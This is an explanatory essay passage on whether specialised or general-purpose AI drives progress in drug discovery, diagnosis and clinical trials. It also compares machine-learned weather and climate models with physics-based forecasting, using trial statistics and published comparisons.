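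Mprosevir is still a useful example for anyone who wants medicines without a race for general AI. A university led the work, and the model that helped to find the drug was about as narrow as an AI system can be. The drug went through a normal sequence of human trials, including a placebo-controlled phase 3 trial that aimed to recruit 1,350 patients, according to MedPath's *Mprosevir*.

### Failures and success rates

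Other AI-derived drugs have failed. Even a well-designed molecule won't work as a treatment if its biological target was poorly chosen. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a possible treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. BenevolentAI's eczema ointment, BEN-2293, was safe in a phase 2a trial in 2023 but did no better than a placebo at relieving itching or inflammation.

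One way to see whether AI improves a drug's odds in clinical trials is to compare how often AI-derived drugs and all drugs advance from each phase. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives an early count for AI-derived drugs, covering trials completed by the end of 2023. The rates for all drugs are the FDA's, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

| Phase | All drugs | AI-derived drugs |
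|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 70% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| 2 | About 33% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 3 | About 25–30% | Too few to estimate |

For drugs in general, multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 6% or 7% of passing all three phases.

The phase 1 result is probably more than luck. If each of the 24 drugs had the usual 70% chance, 21 or more would pass only about 4% of the time. But companies may have preferred familiar targets that they already knew were fairly safe to block, so the explanation may not be better AI. In phase 2, about 3 of 10 ordinary drugs would be expected to succeed, so 4 successes are almost no evidence of an advantage. Bilodeau also warns that the early advantage may not last.

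Specialised AI seems to be good at producing molecules that people can tolerate. There is much less evidence that it is good at choosing what those molecules should do, and one might hope that general models would do better at this.

### General models in the search for ideas

Google's AI co-scientist is a hybrid system built on Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language. Some copies of the model propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the system compares the ideas in a tournament of simulated debates. It then rewrites the best ones and repeats the process. In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis and colleagues asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose which suggestions to pursue, and laboratory staff found that several of the drugs killed leukaemia cells in a dish. One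 was KIRA6, a compound not previously tried against this cancer.

In a separate test at Imperial College London, the co-scientist took two days to propose how some pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Biologists there had spent about a decade reaching the same answer and hadn't yet published it. New Scientist later pointed out that the biologists' earlier work, which the system could read, already contained an important part of the answer. The system had made a connection that experts would recognise as valuable, but the decade of experiments made it much easier to find.

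Ghareeb and colleagues went further towards automating the whole cycle with Robin, which they described in Nature in 2026. Robin is a group of agents that run on general-purpose language models. The researchers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It worked roughly like this:

1. Robin read the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It also proposed a laboratory test and a list of drugs.
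2. People carried out the test, and Robin analysed their data. One of the drugs, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, looked promising.
3. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. People did this too, and the agents found increased activity in a gene that helps cells to get rid of fats.
4. Robin proposed more drugs. One of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, and it worked better in the same test.

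The general models chose the approach, interpreted the results and decided what to try next, while people did all the physical work. This is close to a small version of Amodei's virtual biologist. But ripasudil has only been shown to help cells in a dish, so nobody yet knows whether it would preserve anyone's sight. Finding a new use for an existing drug is also easier than inventing one.

Designing a new molecule usually still requires specialised tools, though a general model can direct them. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues used agents running on GPT-4o to plan a search for small antibodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose a protein language model to suggest mutations, AlphaFold to predict the resulting structures and Rosetta, a physics-based program, to estimate how strongly the antibodies would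 bind. People then produced the 92 resulting antibodies, two of which bound better to recent variants. The specialised tools made predictions that GPT-4o couldn't have made well by itself, while GPT-4o decided how to combine them, which the tools couldn't have done.

By September 2026, agents could do far more of this work without guidance when it was purely theoretical. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a topic and told them to make progress on it, but supplied no ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced proofs and draft papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science. In the sixth area, they could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody has run.

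The two researchers estimate that reviewing the output would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its work. Drug companies would probably find checking even harder, since biology has no equivalent of Lean.

### Diagnosis

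General models have made their clearest advance in diagnosis, which requires knowledge of many diseases at once. Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a short description of a patient, then can ask questions and order tests, each at a simulated price, before settling on a diagnosis. In a study published in Science in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

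Most of this ability seems to come from the general model. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on its own and inside MAI-DxO, which makes the model play five roles, such as choosing tests, challenging the leading diagnosis and watching the cost. The model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, and the full system 79.9%. The extra structure mainly reduced the average cost of tests, from about $7,850 to $2,400 per patient.

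The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians. In practice, a generalist can refer a baffling case to a specialist. A doctor also has to notice what a patient looks like and decide which complaints matter, whereas these patients existed only on paper and the study supplied clear answers to each question. But the gap is very large, and still large for ordinary emergencies, so it would be surprising if such a system were no help in a hospital.

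Specialised systems have stronger evidence from real patients than general models do, but on narrower questions. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI system trained on such scans. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Digital Health, reported that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. In a 2026 follow-up in The Lancet, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was too small to prove that AI was better, but the result showed that the radiologists' lighter workload hadn't made screening worse.

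A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit of AI in breast screening from a specialised system. No collection of such systems would replace MAI-DxO, because someone would need a probable diagnosis before choosing which one to use.

### Direct comparisons

Few researchers have tested specialised and general models on the same biological task. The broadest comparison comes from Google DeepMind's *TxGemma* (2025). The researchers further trained Gemma 2, a small general-purpose language model, on data about drugs. They tested it on 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule would be toxic or reach the brain. It did worse than the best specialised model on 16 tasks and matched or beat it on the other 50, including 26 where it was clearly ahead.

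This is good evidence that a hybrid can compete with specialised systems across much of drug development. On 45 of the tasks, TxGemma also beat the best previous model built to handle many of them at once. But the result gives little reason to think that drug developers need frontier models, because the largest version of TxGemma has 27 billion parameters and can run on a single powerful chip. Its further training on drug data also contributed to its performance.

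Broader training doesn't always improve a model's predictions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in Nature Methods, tested how well five large models trained on data from millions of cells could predict changes in a cell's gene activity if particular genes were switched on or off. None of the five did better than very simple methods, such as adding up the effects of changing each gene separately. These were broad biology models, not chatbots, so the result shows only that training on more kinds of cell hadn't taught them how cells respond to change.

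In another 2025 project, OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences trained a small model related to GPT-4o on protein data and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. More than 30% of its designs for one protein outperformed the natural version, while OpenAI says the figure for conventional screens is typically below 10%. But the companies didn't test a specialised protein model on the same task, so it is unclear how much the language model's general training contributed.

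All of these comparisons used models that were well behind the frontier by the end of 2026. Newer models, whether general or specialised, might do better on some of the tasks.

### Which stages need a general model

Chemists using specialised software produced the drugs that have got furthest, zasocitinib, mprosevir and rentosertib, without needing a general model. They could probably do the same for many other drugs with a known target. If governments stopped all work on general models tomorrow, chemists would find designing molecules somewhat less convenient but would keep the tools they rely on most. Animal studies and human trials need general models even less, although hospitals would lose some help with records and recruitment.

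Progress in choosing targets is harder to judge. Insilico chose one with specialised software, and Robin shows that general models can now contribute a plausible approach and refine it as results come in. Many drugs fail in phase 2, when researchers find out whether they were right about the disease, so a system that chose better targets could be worth more than one that designed better molecules. No drug whose target came from a general model has reached phase 2 so far.

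Open-ended diagnosis is the only task here that now seems to need a general model, and it doesn't need a newer one than already exists. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO ran on o3, the co-scientist on Gemini 2.0 and the Virtual Lab on GPT-4o. Developers had surpassed all three models by late 2026. A policy that slowed the development of frontier models but left existing ones in use would preserve nearly everything AI has demonstrably done for medicine.

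The clinical record is several years out of date, so it can't settle what such a policy would give up. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the FDA still hasn't decided whether to approve it. If an AI agent proposed an excellent new drug target today, the first convincing evidence from patients would probably not arrive until the 2030s.

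## Would more capable AI bring cures sooner?

More capable AI would speed up medicine most if a shortage of intelligence were holding medicine back. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that other shortages matter more. Javorsky is a doctor who has run clinical trials and now directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute. Her essay supports the institute's position in favor of banning superintelligence, since patients would lose little from a ban if superintelligence couldn't do much for them.

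### Javorsky's obstacles

Javorsky points out that medicine already has plenty of knowledge and clever people. By some estimates, medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, but the number of new drugs didn't rise to match. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, about 20% of patients survived at least five years, and fourteen years later the figure is 21.9%.

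Drug research has also become much less productive. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about 80-fold over six decades. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

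These figures show that more knowledge isn't enough, but better reasoning could still help. Nobody can keep up with a literature that doubles every few months, so a system that could read and connect all of it would do something human scientists can't. Javorsky also goes too far when she calls cancer mortality largely flat. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, partly because fewer people smoke.

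Her case is stronger when she names particular obstacles:

| Obstacle | Javorsky's reason | What AI can do about it now |
|---|---|---|
| No complete rules | Nobody can calculate how a body will behave from the laws of physics | Find patterns where good measurements exist, as in breast scans |
| Poor data | Hospitals design health records for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate | Analyse the good datasets, but not repair the bad ones |
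| Misleading animal tests | 97% of cures in mice fail in people | Predict which compounds are likely to be toxic |
| Slow diseases | A trial can't run faster than the disease it studies | Look for early signs that a treatment is working |
| Weak incentives | New antibiotics earn too little to repay the cost of trials | Reduce some of the costs of trials and manufacturing |
| Rigid regulation | A drug that helps 30% of patients may fail because regulators look at the average | Help to design trials and analyse their results |

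AI helps least with incentives. Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020 but patients still can't get. She blames the market, but the researchers had tested halicin only in mice, and by her own figures most such drugs would fail in people anyway.

She would spend money on specialised AI for cancer, on promising cancer research and on removing the obstacles. She puts data first, and told the Center for Humane Technology that the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, is a good model because it collects data on healthy people as well as sick ones. *The Roadmap Forward*, her more detailed plan, includes a national collection of cancer data, trials that test several drugs at once, and a non-profit organisation to take scientifically credible but unprofitable drugs through approval. Regulators would approve drugs earlier on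 condition that companies confirmed the benefit, and would quickly withdraw any that failed.

Javorsky contrasts the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she said society was overinvesting in computing and underinvesting in ways to measure biology. She is probably right about measurement. But if AI companies stopped spending the $540 billion, most of it would not go to cancer research, because their investors hope to profit from many other uses of AI. It is also unclear how much AI investment reduces funding for drug companies. Javorsky says biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, but the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the sector's total funding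 slowed in 2025 but stayed well above its pre-pandemic level.

### Diseases with many causes

Javorsky's first obstacle is a claim about the nature of disease, and Transformer makes the same case in more biological detail. Most people will fall ill with something like cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's, and none of these has a single molecular cause that a drug could correct. Even breast cancer affects more than the breast, because before any cells spread, the tumour releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs to receive them.

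To understand a process like this, researchers have to watch it in a living body, which is difficult with their instruments. A biopsy shows only some of a tumour's cells at one moment. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can follow the same cell as it becomes resistant to a drug. Other measurements are possible but slow. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, told Transformer that nobody could practically scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

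Optimists about superintelligence reply that it would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and find patterns in forgotten data. All of this seems plausible, and Transformer accepts that better experiments would help a lot. But much of the forgotten data is in paper notebooks or old file formats, and it often leaves out variables that turned out to matter. Robots could collect new data, but Kimmel thinks they are still far from matching human hands at delicate laboratory work.

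Javorsky adds that simulating one person for a week would take longer than the age of the universe, even with computer chips covering the Earth. But AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold without simulating every atom, so a model of the body might not have to either. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a comparable record of how a tumour develops.

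### How long trials take and how often they fail

In 2010, Paul and colleagues published a model of drug development that gives typical figures for every stage. It is old, but the numbers fit together, which makes it useful for working out what AI could change:

| Stage | Length | Cost per attempt | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before human trials | 5.5 years | $18.5 million | 65% |
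| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | $15 million | 46% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | $40 million | 66% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | $150 million | 30% |
| Submission and review | 1.5 years | $40 million | 9% |

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports that each approved drug costs $873 million when the cost of failed drugs is included, and that human trials account for 63% of that total.

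Recent figures are mostly worse. Median clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Paul's model gives a drug entering phase 1 about a 12% chance of approval, while Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts it at 6.7%. Estimates differ most for phase 3, where the FDA's round figure implies that 70 to 75% of drugs fail, compared with Paul's 30%. Cancer drugs are harder than average to develop. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and less than a 5% chance of passing them.

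Most of the money spent on drug development also goes on failures. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated that a new drug cost $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including failures. About two-thirds of the larger sum was therefore spent on drugs that never reached patients. Adding the cost of tying up capital during development brought the total to $879.3 million.

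### If everything before human trials were instant

If an AI could instantly choose a target, design a molecule and replace all the animal tests, development in Paul's model would take 8 years instead of 13.5. With the 2025 median of 10 years for clinical development, it would still take about 10 years instead of 15.5, so patients would get the drug roughly a third sooner.

Specialised AI may already have saved some of this time. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing rentosertib's target to a finished molecule, compared with a typical 4 to 5 years. A more capable system that did the same work instantly would save only another 18 months, plus any time it saved on animal tests. Rentosertib entered human trials in 2021, and the main phase 3 results are not due until October 2029.

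### If more drugs succeeded

A more capable AI might also choose better drugs. Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take only one year as AI got better at designing drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who writes about drug development, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. She argues that a better molecule doesn't help a hospital recruit 1,000 patients or make their diseases progress faster.

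She is right about any single trial, but patients are waiting for the first drug that works, and failures can delay it by years. Suppose AI doubled the phase 2 success rate in Paul's model from 34% to 68%. Twice as many of the drugs entering phase 1 would then be approved, and the cost of each approved drug would fall from $873 million to about $576 million. Free and instant discovery would save almost as much money, but it wouldn't yield more approved drugs from the same number of trials.

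The effect on waiting times could be larger still. Imagine that researchers test drugs for a disease one after another, and that each failure uses up the 4 years of phases 1 and 2. If p is the chance of success in phase 2, the average number of failures before the first success is:

(1 − p) / p

At a 34% success rate, this is about 1.9 failures, or nearly 8 years. At 68%, it is about 0.5 failures, or nearly 2 years. Testing the successful drug would take just as long but start about 6 years earlier. In practice, the time saved would be smaller because companies test many drugs at once. This calculation also ignores failures in the other phases. Even so, success rates greatly affect how soon a cure arrives.

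Teslo's best counterexample is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, using rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. Fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. This costs $500 million to $1 billion, and a high success rate won't bring drugs sooner if companies can't afford the trials.

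There is also little sign so far that AI has improved the phase 2 success rate. The newest comparison, in Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026), covers small drug companies over three years. Their AI-enabled drugs succeeded 75% of the time in phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but only about as often as those drugs in phase 2. Roland finds this encouraging, because AI would have been no help if it had only moved weak drugs through phase 1 to fail later. He warns that the sample is small and that success rates for the whole industry haven't changed.

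The early count of AI-derived drugs showed the same pattern, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from it that AI does not yet reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target. For most of the drugs in Roland's sample, researchers used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so these drugs are weak evidence about how well AI chooses new targets.

### Could AI shorten the trials too?

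In a comment published by Asimov Press, a reader of Teslo's essay objected that a miracle drug wouldn't need 15 years of studies, because regulators could see that it worked if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months later. Statistics partly support this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Companies can already stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming.

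Safety testing is harder to speed up. However well a drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000. Some harms also take years to appear. And when a drug is meant to prevent dementia in healthy people, researchers have no dramatic recoveries to observe.

Better *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that reliably predict what patients care about, could shorten many more trials. Bone density, for example, can be measured in place of fractures. Javorsky calls finding better surrogates the most valuable technical problem in medicine, and Teslo shows how much surrogates affect investment. The FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study cited by Teslo found that blood cancers attracted 112% more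 private research money.

AI can search for promising surrogate endpoints, but somebody then has to show that they predict the real outcome. Qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo attributes to scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process rather than a lack of scientific ability. Transformer notes that the argument is somewhat circular, since AI could help find surrogates that speed up trials, but it would need data from trials running at today's speed.

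More capable AI might help more with the design and management of trials. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) describes *digital twins*, models that predict how an individual patient's illness will develop. If researchers could trust predictions of how patients would do without the drug, they might need fewer people on a placebo. They could also adjust a trial as results came in and stop testing an ineffective drug sooner.

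The strongest argument for general AI here is that it would supply enough labour to work on the obstacles themselves. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by 3 months. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using AI to match patients to trials, as Jin and colleagues did with GPT-4. Agents could also draft regulatory documents and plan the next trial during the current one. Removing even a year of delay would benefit everyone waiting for the drug without making the trial less careful.

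But much of this is ordinary office work that existing models can already do, so it isn't a strong reason to build more capable ones. Governments could remove other delays without AI. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

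COVID-19 vaccines show how much faster trials can go, even without general AI, when people are determined to speed them up. *Global Trends in R&D* (2021) reports that they took an average of seven months from the first human trial to emergency authorisation, against a median of 9 years and 4 months for other recent vaccines. Javorsky considers the vaccines a poor model for cancer because COVID-19 symptoms appear within days, volunteers were easy to find, and scientists had worked on the technology for a decade. She is right that a cancer trial couldn't take seven months, but the gap is so large that some of the usual delay must come from money and organisation rather than biology.

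In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) extend Barnett's point about MRI scanners. They think the world economy is too small to support the most ambitious treatments, and that general AI would help patients mostly by making the world richer. That claim is harder to test than a treatment in a clinical trial.

### Demsas and Piper on cancer

The journalists Jerusalem Demsas and Kelsey Piper took opposite sides in a live debate for their magazine, The Argument. Piper expects AI to transform society but doubts that it will cure cancer. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) is less convinced that AI could cause human extinction but is cautiously optimistic about it curing cancer.

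Demsas argues that AI excels at matching patterns, which is a large part of diagnosing and treating cancer. Nearly everyone whose breast cancer is found before it spreads survives at least five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has reached other organs. She thinks that if AI helped doctors catch most cancers early, medicine would be well on the way to a cure.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of early detection. Five-year survival is counted from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier can raise the survival rate even if patients die on the same day they would have otherwise. Screening also picks up some cancers that would never have caused harm. Her example also gives little support to the case for general AI, since specialised systems already read breast scans well. In 2021, about a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical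 or bowel cancer, and a model that reads scans can't help people who haven't been scanned.

Piper objects that language models do best at tasks whose results someone can check, and curing cancer involves many tasks where nobody can. For example, a model can produce a convincing argument for a drug target in minutes, but the first serious test of that target comes years later, in phase 2 trials. This delay makes it hard to train a model to choose targets well, though not impossible, because there are thousands of old trials to learn from.

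Even a cure may not reach the people who need it. Demsas's notes to the debate cite hepatitis C drugs, which cure about 95% of patients who take them, and a finding that two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

### Evidence that would settle it

Phase 2 results over the next few years would be the most informative, especially for drugs whose targets AI chose. If AI doubled the success rate, fewer than 20 completed trials would probably be enough to show it. An increase from 34% to 50% would also be valuable, but researchers would need about 70 trials to detect it, and the early count of AI-derived drugs had only 10. Researchers would also have to separate new targets from familiar ones, because companies could raise their success rates just by choosing safer, familiar targets.

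If AI labour can remove the obstacles, the 10-year median for trials should also start to fall as companies adopt AI, first through faster enrolment and shorter gaps between trials. If companies use AI widely and the median doesn't fall, that would support Javorsky and Teslo's view that the remaining delays require reform to fix or are unavoidable.

Neither measure would show whether medicine needs *more capable* general models, because specialised tools or today's models could produce the same improvement. Researchers could test this more directly by having successive generations of models predict the results of phase 2 trials before publication. They could start now and have useful results within a year or two. If each generation predicted much better than the last, a freeze on frontier development would probably harm patients considerably. If the newest models did no better than older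 ones, the money would be better spent on collecting data.

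## Weather, climate and ecological modelling

Weather is one of the best fields in which to judge specialised AI because forecasters can check a forecast on the day it covers, whereas it may take ten years to learn whether an AI chose a good drug target. AI weather models have gone from research papers to daily use in about four years, and none of the leading ones is a language model.

### How a machine-learned weather model works

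For a conventional forecast, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses physical equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change. A machine-learning model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change.

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, or reconstruction of past weather. Balloons, satellites, ships and weather stations measure only part of the atmosphere at any time, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps with a physics-based model that stays close to the measurements. This gives a complete hourly picture of the world's weather over several decades.

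ECMWF runs its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. The latest version, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026, works roughly like this:

1. In training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at points about 31 km apart and at up to 14 heights. It predicts the state six hours later, and the training process adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The examples come from ERA5 and cover 1979 to 2022.
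2. Developers train it further on ECMWF's operational records from 2018 to 2024, which are closer to the data it will receive in daily use.
3. To make a forecast, ECMWF gives the model the current state of the atmosphere, which the physics-based system has estimated from the latest observations.
4. The model predicts six hours ahead, takes that prediction as its new starting point and predicts another six. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.

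Errors can build up over sixty steps. Developers therefore also train AIFS to continue from its own predictions, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains.

Nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow. Weather services therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. If 10 out of 50 forecasts contain a storm, the chance of a storm is about 20%. A common way to score an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

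CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two random picks from the ensemble. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ, to give credit for showing uncertainty. If the temperature reaches 34°C, an ensemble split evenly between 30°C and 34°C has an average error of 2. Two random picks also differ by 2 on average, and half of that is subtracted, so the ensemble scores 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 32°C scores 2, which is worse.

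Developers trained many early AI weather models to make a single forecast with the smallest possible squared error. A model minimizes that error by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could hit either of two towns, the average is a weak storm over both, which nobody expects. This is a serious problem for forecasting extreme weather.

### Comparisons with physics-based forecasts

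Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS, ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system, beats its physics-based system on most measures. When the ensemble version of AIFS entered service, ECMWF (2025) said that it made forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF has since added ocean waves to AIFS (*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, 2026).

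In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's newest model, released in September 2026. The model produces an ensemble of 64 forecasts and takes in satellite images directly, so it can start a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. To test it fairly, they trained a version on data up to the end of 2023 and compared its forecasts with the weather of 2024.

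| AI model | What it forecast | Reduction in error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Most measures, several days ahead | Typically 5–15% | Haiden and Chevallier |
| AIFS | Rain and snow, several days ahead | About 10% | Haiden and Chevallier |
| AIFS with waves | Wave height | About 10% | *Representing the Surface Ocean* |
| WeatherNext 3 | Temperature at weather stations, short range | Up to 40% | Rasp and colleagues |
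| WeatherNext 3 | Rain and snow, short range | Up to 60%, 30% or 10% | Rasp and colleagues |

The three figures for WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts come from comparisons with satellite estimates, ground radar and rain gauges. The 60% figure, from the satellite comparison, is the least convincing because the developers trained the model to reproduce those same estimates. The tests also went no higher than 4 mm of rain in six hours, so they are a poor guide to how well the model would predict floods.

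Still, progress has been fast. Physics-based forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of useful range per decade. Rasp and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3, which appeared a little over a year after its predecessor, gained about six hours over it for the upper atmosphere. For tropical cyclones, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

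AI models have a more mixed record at predicting storm strength. AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based system, but tends to underestimate their strength. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models usually did better on hot and cold extremes and on the paths of cyclones, while physics-based models tended to be better at peak intensity. Results for heavy rain were mixed.

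ECMWF's technical advisers found that AIFS predicted everyday wind near the ground better than the physics-based system, especially over Europe, with larger gains over flatter land. More detailed physics-based models can still be more accurate locally. Messori and colleagues cite a comparison with weather stations in California, where AI models did about as well as global physics-based models but clearly worse than a high-resolution regional one.

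Some of the largest gains come from combining physics models with AI models. Before the floods in northern China in July 2023, a detailed regional physics model gave useful warning of 400 mm of rain about 3 days ahead. In a later experiment, researchers supplied the same model with large-scale forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, and the useful lead time grew to 8.5 days.

### Record-breaking weather

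A model trained on past weather may be poor at forecasting weather that has no precedent. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that broke local monthly records from 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, with each place and time counted separately.

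ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat all the AI models on these records at nearly every range, although most of the AI models did better on ordinary days. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

The comparison may have been unfair, though. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that Zhang's team had tested AI models that predict an average. The physics-based forecast was one possible course of the weather, so it could reach extremes. Wessel's team instead compared ensembles with ensembles, using the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every forecast from the AI model WeatherNext 2.

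This is strong evidence that AI can forecast record heat, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, although the corrected forecasts still did worse than the AI models on more complete scores. The gap was smaller when forecasts were compared with weather station readings, with WeatherNext 2 and a second AI model missing 50–52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missing 62–63%. The result also depends on which dataset is used to identify records. Two standard datasets for 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records but shared only 317,268. The AI models lost most of their lead when judged by the dataset Zhang's team mainly used.

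Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather, but their formal review covers only journal papers, which excludes Wessel's study. The review's evidence is also mostly about AI models that make single forecasts, though Zhang's team told Physics World that it was now testing ensembles too. For heat, the older finding probably applies more to single-forecast models than to AI in general. Wessel's team did not test storms or extreme rain, for which records are rarer and harder to study.

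An AI weather model can apply what it has learned in one place to another, but has trouble when its training data contains nothing similar. In 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the region's maximum in the training data, and both AIFS and GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues, whose work Messori's team reviews, think the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. But when they trained a different AI model on data without any strong tropical cyclones, it struggled to predict the most powerful ones.

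### From weather to climate

That problem is more serious for climate. A weather forecast depends mostly on the present state of the atmosphere, while a climate projection describes typical weather decades from now and depends on greenhouse gases, the oceans and ice. Developers can keep a weather model up to date by retraining it as the world warms, and Google trained the public version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to June 2026. But developers have no data from 2100 with which to train a model to project the climate of that time.

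Some researchers get round this by training AI on physics-based simulations, which can include warmer climates. This produces an *emulator*, a fast imitation of a slow model. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, can simulate about 1,500 years of weather in a day on a single chip. Scientists can therefore explore far more possibilities than they could with a supercomputer, but an emulator reproduces the mistakes of the simulation it was trained on.

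Other models keep some of the physics. Google's NeuralGCM uses standard equations for large-scale air movement and a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) explains that developers trained the network to make up the difference between the equations' output and ERA5 over periods from six hours to five days. Climate scientists call such models hybrids, but they contain no general-purpose model.

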